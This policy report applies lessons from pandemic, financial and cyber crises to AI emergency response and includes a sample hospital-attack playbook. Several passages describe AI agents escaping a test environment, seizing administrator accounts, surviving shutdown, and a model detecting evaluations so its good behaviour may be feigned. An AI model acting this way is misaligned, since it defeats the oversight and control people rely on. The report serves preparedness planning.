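Nobody has a base rate for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. If experts put the annual probability of the £200 billion failure anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent, its five-year likelihood would run from 0.5 to 14 per cent, its score from 2 to 4, and its expected cost from £1 billion to £30 billion. In March 2026, another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), responded to a question about the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI by pointing to the AI Security Institute. The institute can measure what a model is able to do, but estimating the probability of a disaster also requires judging who will use the model and how good the defences will be.

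The UK already scores some risks that are nearly as uncertain. "Disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. For a digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Such ranges are too wide for ranking risks but can still help with planning. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the UK's method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. A department can work through a scenario without knowing its exact probability and still find, for example, that it has no way of contacting cloud companies at night.

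Scoring risks separately also understates the chance that several things go wrong together. If two services each have a 5 per cent chance of failing within five years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. If both rely on one AI provider, and that provider has a 4 per cent chance over the same period of a failure that stops them both, the chance that both fail is at least 4 per cent, or 16 times as high. The register partly addresses this by including knock-on failures in single scenarios. The national power outage scenario, for instance, includes the loss of water, communications and transport. The new entries in the guide include no equivalent for a shared AI model, although the two new risks to data infrastructure are similar.

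Rapid change in a risk is a harder problem, because the five-year formula assumes a constant annual probability. If the probability of the large failure started at 0.5 per cent and doubled each year, the five-year likelihood would be about 15 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, and the score would rise from 3 to 4. The UK government's chronic risks analysis predates the autonomous cyber-espionage of late 2025, and ministers have promised a new edition only before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

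According to the Cabinet Office, officials now update the risks in the classified assessment more often, on a rolling basis, and a review of the method is considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. More frequent revision helps only if someone notices that a scenario is out of date, so it would make sense to reopen an AI entry whenever tests find an important new capability.

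Scenarios also last longer if they describe capabilities instead of particular models. After COVID-19 exposed the limits of planning around influenza, the government widened its pandemic scenarios to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. An AI scenario could likewise describe an agent, from any developer, that can take over administrator accounts and survive a first attempt to remove it. The Government Office for Science has published five possible futures for AI up to 2030, ranging from slow progress to a take-off with "severe risks" (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). These are meant for testing policy, so an emergency planner would still have to work out what might happen on a particular day.

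Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. The public register leaves out some sensitive risks and groups others, plotting each group at its average score, which can hide one very dangerous scenario among several mild ones. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to disable the water supply would also help an attacker. Some risks are made public later. A cyber-attack on the police was in the classified assessment but "not yet in the public version", according to a document published by the UK Parliament, and it appeared in the public register in July 2026. Local emergency planners can also use the classified assessment. But the response to an AI emergency would depend heavily on developers and cloud companies, and the version written for businesses is the public register. If loss of control appears only in an internal government register, the firms that would have to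 shut a system down may never see the scenario they are supposed to prepare for.

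## Why pandemic preparedness failed in 2020

A country can rank a threat high on its risk register and still be unprepared for it. For years before COVID-19, the UK ranked an influenza pandemic as the most severe civil emergency it could face. It had a national strategy for one and had rehearsed it, and many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called that belief "dangerously mistaken" in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). Official figures put UK deaths involving COVID-19 at more than 225,000 by June 2023.

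### Planning for influenza and little else

In *Module 1*, Hallett (2024) traces much of the failure to the scenarios behind the register. The 2019 assessment had only two for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza that killed 200 and harmed another 2,000. Assessors had based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002–03 before it died out. Neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, so nobody had to plan for one.

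From 2008 to 2019, risk assessments also stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for such a plan, the government disclosed none, and Hallett is not satisfied that one ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus identified in 2012, had already shown that such a pandemic was possible. Hammond is right that planners must choose, but adding one more pandemic scenario would have taken little work compared with the large gap it would have closed.

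Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, thought that preparing to cope with a pandemic rather than to stop one was a bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. The 2011 influenza strategy took this approach because planners assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. Hancock had an obvious interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, but the two errors are connected. Influenza usually spreads from person to person faster than COVID-19 did, which makes contact tracing less useful, so planners who thought only about influenza had less reason to build systems that might have contained a different virus.

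### Exercises that changed too little

Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016 with more than 950 participants, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017). It showed that the UK's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and officials drew 22 lessons from it. On 9 June 2020 a health minister told the House of Lords that the government had accepted all the recommendations (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 9th June 2020*, 2020). Later that month, more than three years after the exercise, an internal review counted eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has since released the review.

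The count is an imperfect measure of progress. Officials marked their strategy for antiviral drugs as "ongoing" partly because they review it continually. But they marked two lessons about overwhelmed hospitals as complete based on unpublished briefing papers, while the health service was still writing the guidance for its staff.

Completing all 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus would not have been enough, because the exercise began in the seventh week of an outbreak and did not test ways to stop the virus spreading. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020. Participants responded to a simulated MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. The body that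 represents English councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

Officials often blamed the delays on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The board in charge of the Cygnus lessons did not meet for a year from November 2018. But it had missed its deadlines before then, and in August 2017 Hammond was already warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The Brexit preparations also gave the government about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of medical supply chains.

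The United States had much less time than Britain to act on its main rehearsal. Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ended in August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month in which the country confirmed its first case of COVID-19. In the exercise's scenario, tourists spread an influenza virus from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. There appears to be no public count like the British one.

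### Confused responsibilities and unchallenged advice

Crimson Contagion also left participants unsure which federal agency did what, according to a summary on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Hallett found similar confusion in Britain and called its planning institutions "labyrinthine". In 2017, for example, Public Health England, the health protection agency, found that it shared health duties at the border with the border force, local authorities, the health service and the animal health agency. No document explained how they should work together. The agency wrote a description of their roles, but ports still lacked finished emergency plans when COVID-19 arrived.

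Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society. A health department can run a response to an outbreak in hospitals, but it has no authority over schools, borders or the economy. The government has promised new guidance for lead departments, which suggests it intends to keep the model in some form.

Ministers seldom challenged what experts told them, and the experts mostly answered the questions they received. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group on respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that official requests filled the group's agendas and left no time for the unexpected. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the group, thought advisers should keep to their brief, but Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought they should spend about a fifth of their time on subjects the government has not raised.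 Hallett agreed with Whitty and also recommended "red teams" of outsiders to look for faults in official plans. Whitty's rule seems better, because ministers cannot ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned.

### Slow data and systems that could not grow

Public Health England expected to test a few hundred people with a dangerous new disease. Its former head, Duncan Selbie, said that it had never planned for mass testing and that nobody had arranged extra laboratory capacity before 2020. England also planned to treat only a small number of patients. After the Ebola outbreak of 2013–16, it set up four specialist centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

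Testing was also the main source of data. In January 2017, government modellers had discussed how a shortage of laboratories would limit what they knew during a pandemic. The UK stopped community testing in spring 2020, just as the virus was starting to spread quickly, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Officials then had to judge its spread largely from people who were already seriously ill. American officials had received a similar warning from a review of the US response to Ebola, which found weaknesses even in measuring how fast the disease was spreading, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*.

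Another problem was getting stockpiled protective equipment to the staff who needed it. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, said that the country as a whole never ran out, but that some places ran short and some staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said that it was hard to get supplies out of the stockpile quickly.

### What the delay cost

Hallett's second report, on decisions during the pandemic, calls the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". She found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do earlier (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025)). The belief that Britain was well prepared contributed to the delay. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, she found that "misleading assurances" from the health department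 made it harder to see how urgent the situation was.

Modelling cited in the second report suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The exact number depends on how people would have behaved, but it is large because infections that double every three days multiply fivefold in a week.

### An index that ranked the US and UK highest

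The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the UK second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the index found that no country was fully prepared. New Zealand came 35th but had far fewer Covid-19 deaths per head than the United States or the UK.

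An early study, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020), compared wealthy democracies and found that their scores on the index were a poor guide to how well they responded to the pandemic. Another early study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for factors such as age. It also found that countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

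Ledesma and colleagues (2023) defend the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely, so raw figures make them look worse. Using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, the study found that higher scores went with lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution, but correcting for age and undercounted deaths is sensible.

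The index may therefore help to distinguish countries with functioning laboratories from those without, but be of little use in predicting which rich country will do best. It could record that a country had a plan, but not whether leaders would act on it in time. An index of readiness for AI emergencies would have the same weakness if it scored countries on whether they had a testing institute or a reporting law.

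### What worked

Some preparations helped. The draft pandemic law written after Cygnus became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The UK also had "sleeping" research contracts, agreed in advance, that it could activate in an outbreak. Officials had widened three of them beyond influenza after Cygnus, and used one to survey how the public was responding to official messages.

Vaccines were the greatest success. The UK government ordered several candidates before trials had shown which would work, accepting that it might waste money on failures. On 8 December 2020 the UK became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. The United States took similar risks through Operation Warp Speed. The Oxford team was also able to move quickly because it had already been developing a vaccine against MERS.

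South Korea had the most relevant experience. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. The country then changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it tested widely from early 2020. Wormald told the inquiry that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak than the UK could. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, thought that learning from countries like this might have spared the UK its first lockdown.

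Recent experience can also mislead governments. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security. The AI agent breaches of July 2026 might do the same, since the agents caused little lasting damage and a government could conclude that companies will always be able to repair it.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Delay is dangerous with an AI agent that copies itself for the same reason it is in a pandemic. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would grow about 4,000-fold in 12 hours, roughly the time between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the removal of its agents' administrator accounts. Those agents did not multiply like this, and an agent that did would eventually run out of computers it could reach. Early detection helps much less with AI shocks that do not grow, such as a failure at a major AI provider, which hits all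 its customers at once.

Planning for several scenarios matters even more for AI. In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, the policy researcher Akash Wasil points out that all pandemics involve biological agents, whereas AI threats range from terrorists misusing a model to systems escaping control, and that scientists understand pathogens better than frontier models. No government could write a detailed plan for every possible AI emergency. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, recommended general capabilities that officials can combine as needed. For AI, these might include a way to reach cloud companies at any hour and staff who can read an AI agent's logs.

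The lesson of the unfinished exercises applies equally to AI. Wasil noticed a similar gap in US policy under President Biden, which ordered tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities but left open what the government should do if it found any. A test result that nobody has to act on is much like the 12 actions from Exercise Alice. Clear responsibilities and outside challenge matter for the same reasons as in a pandemic, although many of the people with the expertise to challenge official advice work for AI companies.

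The comparison between pandemics and AI emergencies also fails in other ways. A virus mutates, but it cannot recognise a test or read a containment plan, as an AI model might. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model can tell when it is being evaluated, so its developers no longer know whether its good behaviour is genuine. Human attackers can also change tactics after learning how the authorities responded last time, which makes it riskier to follow Hallett's recommendation that governments publish the findings of every exercise within three months. She allows exceptions for national security, and AI exercises would probably need more of them than pandemic exercises. When findings are withheld, officials would need another way to make sure that somebody completes the follow-up work.

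A developer can shut down an AI model, at least until somebody steals it or releases its weights, whereas nobody could shut down COVID-19. But private control also makes an AI emergency harder for governments to track. In 2020 they could count hospital admissions and deaths themselves, while companies hold most of the evidence about an AI agent.

An AI shock may do most of its harm within hours. Britain built mass testing after the pandemic had begun, at enormous cost, and the first vaccines took most of a year. The most useful precedent from 2020 for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face may be the sleeping contract, because the government chooses the experts and agrees the terms before it needs them.

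## What financial and cyber crises show about fast response

Financial regulators and cyber-security teams have more experience than health officials with emergencies that unfold in hours. Since 2008, regulators have gained powers to close banks over a weekend, and exchanges have adopted rules that stop trading before anyone knows why prices are falling.

### Closing a bank over a weekend

On the weekend of 13–14 September 2008, US officials failed to find a buyer for Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday. Officials had no legal procedure for keeping the useful parts of an investment bank running while they closed the rest. A day later, a large fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were no longer worth a full dollar, and investors rushed to take their money out of similar funds. Congress approved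 a $700 billion rescue programme only on 3 October, after the House of Representatives had voted down an earlier version.

Ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, regulators closed Washington Mutual, a bank about half Lehman's size. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same evening, and branches opened as usual the next morning. The FDIC had long had the power to sell failed ordinary banks this way, but not firms like Lehman. Some of Washington Mutual's creditors lost heavily, which may have frightened lenders to other banks, but depositors kept their money and their accounts.

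Governments then created resolution regimes, which give authorities similar powers over the largest financial firms. The authorities can move a failing bank's business to a buyer or a temporary "bridge" bank, or write down its debts so that investors bear the losses. To ensure that investors can absorb those losses, the largest global banks must have capital and long-term debt worth at least 18 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. They also write plans for their own closure, known as "living wills". In 2016 US regulators told five of the biggest American banks that their plans were not credible and made them revise the plans.

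The new powers had mixed results in March 2023. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning. US regulators closed the bank, found no buyer that weekend and guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell the bank's British arm to HSBC for £1 before markets opened on Monday. A week later the Swiss government had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse agreed in advance, but chose instead to use emergency legislation to push through a takeover by UBS.

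An AI developer could write a living will too, listing every place where a model is running, who can stop it, and which hospitals or banks would need a replacement. A regulator that had tested such a list beforehand might have spotted the version that OpenAI overlooked during its shutdown in July 2026. But AI responders will not get the quiet weekend that bank regulators count on, since OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face on a Saturday.

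### Automatic halts after the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used an automated program to sell share-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its rate of selling on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, with much of the drop occurring within minutes.

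At 2:45 pm, software at the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The existing market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a fall of at least 10 per cent.

Regulators have since tightened the rules. US share markets now use these thresholds:

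| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| It falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| It falls 20% | Markets close for the day |
| A large company's share price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% either side of its recent average | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |

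The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 pm. The rules cover every US exchange, because in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while people kept selling them elsewhere. An AI agent could similarly move to a second provider if only the first had blocked it.

The five-second pause worked before anyone knew the cause. Experts still disagree about how much the fund manager's sale mattered, and US prosecutors didn't charge Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel, until 2015. Responders to an AI emergency will often have to act before they know the cause, too. A rule can help them if it depends on something easy to observe. For example, OpenAI's test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. A rule that stopped a test as soon as its agents got online could have stopped the tests in May, about six weeks before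 the breach.

### WannaCry and the question of who led

WannaCry ransomware hit the National Health Service (NHS) on Friday 12 May 2017, and no automatic rule protected it. The attack locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, out of some of their devices, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It also infected 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but were disrupted, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems themselves. They did so because national bodies had not told them early enough what else to do.

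The health department had a plan that set out who should do what, but had never tested it locally. Staff called NHS England, NHS Digital or the police. The department normally led on cyber-security, while NHS England led on major incidents. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 pm, declared a major incident at 4 pm and took charge at 6:45 pm. Many trusts could no longer use email, so their staff shared information on WhatsApp, which worked well.

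That evening, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the ransomware from locking more devices. The ransomware was programmed to stop if it got an answer from an unregistered web address. Hutchins registered the address to study the attack, without knowing that this would stop it. The NHS was also fortunate that the attack came on a Friday, since most GP practices close at weekends. Even so, NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. It recorded no harm to patients, but it relied on trusts to report any.

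The attack was also preventable. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and NHS Digital had sent two alerts asking trusts to install it. But NHS Digital could not order a trust to act, and the department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

An AI emergency could cause the same confusion over who is in charge, particularly while its cause is unknown. The 46 trusts are perhaps the more useful warning, because if officials can't quickly tell hospitals which AI system is dangerous, some hospitals will switch off every AI system, including those that patients depend on. Governments also can't count on someone finding an off switch by accident, as Marcus Hutchins did.

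### A supplier's mistake at CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The file contained 21 items of data where the company's software expected 20, and Windows computers crashed when they tried to read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but they included machines used by airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

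Many of the computers kept crashing on restart, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often one machine at a time, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of affected systems were back online after six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

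No government could have decided anything useful in those 78 minutes. Sending the file to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike now does, would have been the most effective protection. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of its software, but that setting did not apply to files of this type. An AI provider that updates a model for all its customers at once runs a similar risk. If agents had already changed records or deleted files, someone would still have to check what they had done after the provider stopped the faulty version.

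### How financial authorities reacted to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix important software first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of five of the largest US banks about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting. Three days later, Canada's central bank met with the country's major banks.

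The Washington meeting "produced no rules, no written record, and no public statement", according to Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Shah wants agencies to decide beforehand when to call such meetings and who must attend, and to send a confidential summary afterwards that each bank passes to its board's risk committee. He argues that without a written record, each bank's lawyers will reconstruct the warning for themselves, though officials may fear that a record would come out in court. A summary would also help banks that did not attend. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency alone oversees 961 banks, 695 of them with assets under $1 billion (OCC, 2026).

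By May the main problem was the volume of repairs. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* cites sources who said that Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-risk flaws, and that banks had to fix in days what might previously have waited for weeks. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC postponed some cyber-security examinations of the largest banks to give them time. People familiar with the decision said examiners stayed in touch with the banks. In June, a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that the government had "slashed" the number of bank examiners and was curtailing their powers. A short delay is sensible when the same engineers must answer the examiners and repair the flaws,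 but it is riskier if fewer examiners are left to catch up afterwards.

In a joint statement on 15 May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) advised firms to fix flaws faster and to prepare for attacks through their suppliers. They said explicitly that they were not adding new expectations.

The European Central Bank (ECB) went furthest. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, its chief supervisor, Claudia Buch (2026), gave the euro zone's largest banks until 31 October to submit plans with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. She also postponed an annual questionnaire to free up the banks' staff. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts" (Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*).

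Buch sent her letter on 7 July, three months after the Washington meeting, and the plans were due almost seven months after it. That is quick for banking supervision, but an AI model can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, according to *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). The ESRB, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

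The ESRB also worries that banks with many flaws to repair at once will have to choose between leaving some open and installing fixes with less testing. A bank that cuts testing too far could crash its own systems, as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its customers'. Buch's letter asks for procedures that allow rapid repairs without disrupting operations. That is the right aim, but it leaves each bank to decide how much testing it can skip.

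As a bank supervisor, the ECB could order euro zone banks to look for flaws, but it could not give them access to Mythos, the model their American competitors were using to find them. Talks between the EU and Anthropic had stalled by late May, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026), and Canepa reported in July that euro zone banks still could not use the model.

### Borrowing to build AI

AI could also cause a financial crisis even if no AI system fails or is misused. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses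 Threat* (2026). The Bank estimates that these companies owe or might have to pay just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)).

Investors could lose confidence in AI's future profits. Companies might then struggle to refinance their debts, and lenders with no obvious connection to AI could take losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already warned that outside lenders and investors would finance about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years. Some in the industry expected that spending to exceed $5 trillion. The 2026 report does not forecast a crash. Expectations about AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July, and the UK's financial system had coped.

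Central banks know how to handle much of this. They can lend to solvent banks and make banks hold more capital without understanding how a model works. They can do less if a cloud company fails and its customers need it to stay running. Britain has special insolvency procedures that keep energy and water suppliers operating, and used one for the energy company Bulb in 2021. It has no equivalent for cloud companies.

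### Powers, data and money

Financial authorities can act quickly because they have legal powers, frequent data and money. The largest US banks report on their available cash every business day. When British government bonds fell sharply in September 2022, the Bank of England announced that it would buy them and began the same day. No AI authority has all three. The European Commission has legal powers over AI developers, but no daily record of what their AI agents are doing and no emergency fund. An AI authority with money could hire responders at short notice. It could also compensate a company that shut down the wrong customer on its orders, which might make companies quicker to obey.

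Having all three does not guarantee success. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the alert of 27 June 2026.

Governments will also find it hard to strike the kind of bargain with AI developers that they have with banks. Banks accept close supervision partly because they get benefits such as deposit insurance and the right to borrow from the central bank. AI developers receive no comparable protection. Governments could offer them legal protection for sharing information or help against foreign hackers, but those benefits are smaller.

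Governments can do some of the preparation before they agree on a permanent authority. Chatham House notes that negotiators had drafted limits on a group of greenhouse gases years before countries adopted them in 2016. It recommends that governments similarly prepare emergency powers over AI, subject to judicial limits, that take effect when predefined conditions are met.

### The cost of stopping by rule

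China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had sold early because they feared the halt would trap them. The two thresholds were also so close that trading had little room to settle after the first pause.

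Trading pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders were less willing to buy funds that held paused shares because those funds were harder to value.

AI would add a measurement problem. It is easy to check whether a share index has fallen 7 per cent, but software that monitors AI agents has to judge whether their behaviour is dangerous. If one in 10,000 agents were dangerous, and a monitor stopped 99 per cent of the dangerous agents but also 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would stop about 100 harmless agents for each dangerous one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous agents are rare.

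Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each stop would do. Pausing 100 coding agents for five minutes is a nuisance, while pausing 100 systems that help run hospitals could injure people. Automatic rules therefore suit short pauses where little depends on the system, such as in a developer's test environment. For a longer shutdown of a widely used model, a person needs to weigh the harm of stopping it against the harm of leaving it running, and should know beforehand which services would stop.

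## Government contingency plans and incident playbooks

Officials need to work out which services a shutdown would stop and record the answer in a contingency plan before an attack, because there won't be time during one. The plan covers a whole class of emergency and establishes who coordinates the response. Under the plan, each playbook covers one type of incident in enough detail for a duty officer to follow.

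A usable playbook begins with a scenario, so that everyone prepares for the same event. It lists observable triggers and sets out what responders may do at each level of severity. It names the decision-makers and their deputies, and lists their actions for the first hour and the first day. It also covers communications, the conditions for standing down and the review afterwards. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the questions of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency and who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading. A plan is not ready if it leaves either task to a committee that has yet to meet.

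### An example: AI agents attacking hospitals

In this invented case, an agent system breaks into hospital networks early on a Saturday through a shared supplier of scheduling software. It locks staff out and alters patient records. In the reasonable worst case, it reaches 40 hospitals within 12 hours, and nobody knows who operates it. The system is hosted on a cloud company's servers, so the company can switch it off. Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machines.

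| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One hospital finds unauthorised software acting in its systems | Duty officer at the national cyber agency | Call the hospital, its suppliers and the likely host |
| Alert | A second hospital reports the same within six hours, or care suffers at the first | Duty officer | Warn all hospitals; ask the host to save the evidence and suspend the suspect accounts |
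| Emergency | Ten hospitals report it, or it continues after a suspension | Director of the response, or a deputy if the director does not answer within 15 minutes | Order a wider shutdown, if the law allows; move patients between regions |

None of the triggers requires proof of motive, or even proof that the software is an AI agent. Responses that could do more harm if mistaken require more evidence. One report is enough to justify a phone call, since a needless call does almost no harm, but a wider shutdown requires more because it could cut off other customers, possibly including other hospitals.

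| Time since the alert | Actions |
|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | The duty officer calls the health ministry and the host's emergency line, and sends hospitals a prepared warning that names the supplier |
| 15–60 minutes | Hospitals disconnect the supplier's software and keep other systems running. The host copies the suspect machines' data, suspends them and lists the customers who would lose service in a wider shutdown |
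| 1–6 hours | Analysts study the logs with an AI model that the agency approved in advance. Hospitals use paper where they cannot trust electronic records. The host looks for other copies of the system |
| 6–24 hours | Other cloud companies search for the same activity. A second shift takes over. One named official briefs the public at fixed times |

The warning names the supplier because some hospitals, lacking better advice, shut down uninfected systems during WannaCry. The host copies the data first because a hurried shutdown can destroy evidence. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article by Matthews, describes official US guidance from 2022 that lists lost evidence and failed communications among the dangers of the first two days after a cyber-attack. Because communications can fail, every duty officer needs a printed contact list and a phone that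 doesn't depend on the hospitals' network.

The director ends the response once 48 hours have passed without new activity, someone other than the host has checked that no copy is still running, and hospitals have corrected the altered records. OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July 2026 is a good reason for the independent check. A review follows within 30 days, and each change it recommends gets an owner and a deadline, which the actions from Exercise Alice never had.

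The numbers in this playbook are guesses. A threshold of ten hospitals may be far too high for a small country, and officials would need to rehearse the playbook to find out.

### The US cyber plan

The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. It is based on a presidential directive from that year, PPD-41, and a 2014 law, according to *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The plan divides a response into parallel tasks: helping the victim protect its systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence and restoring the victim's operations.

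CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) keeps this structure. It separates detection from response, lists the main decisions in each phase and, as DataGuidance notes, adds a defined path for participants from outside the federal government. The severity scale, which dates from 2016, has six levels:

| Level | Meaning | Use of the draft plan |
|---|---|---|
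| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | None |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | None |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | Some coordination, depending on scale |
| 3, orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on security, public safety or the economy | Usually the full plan |
| 4, red | Likely to have significant consequences | Usually the full plan |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives | Usually the full plan |

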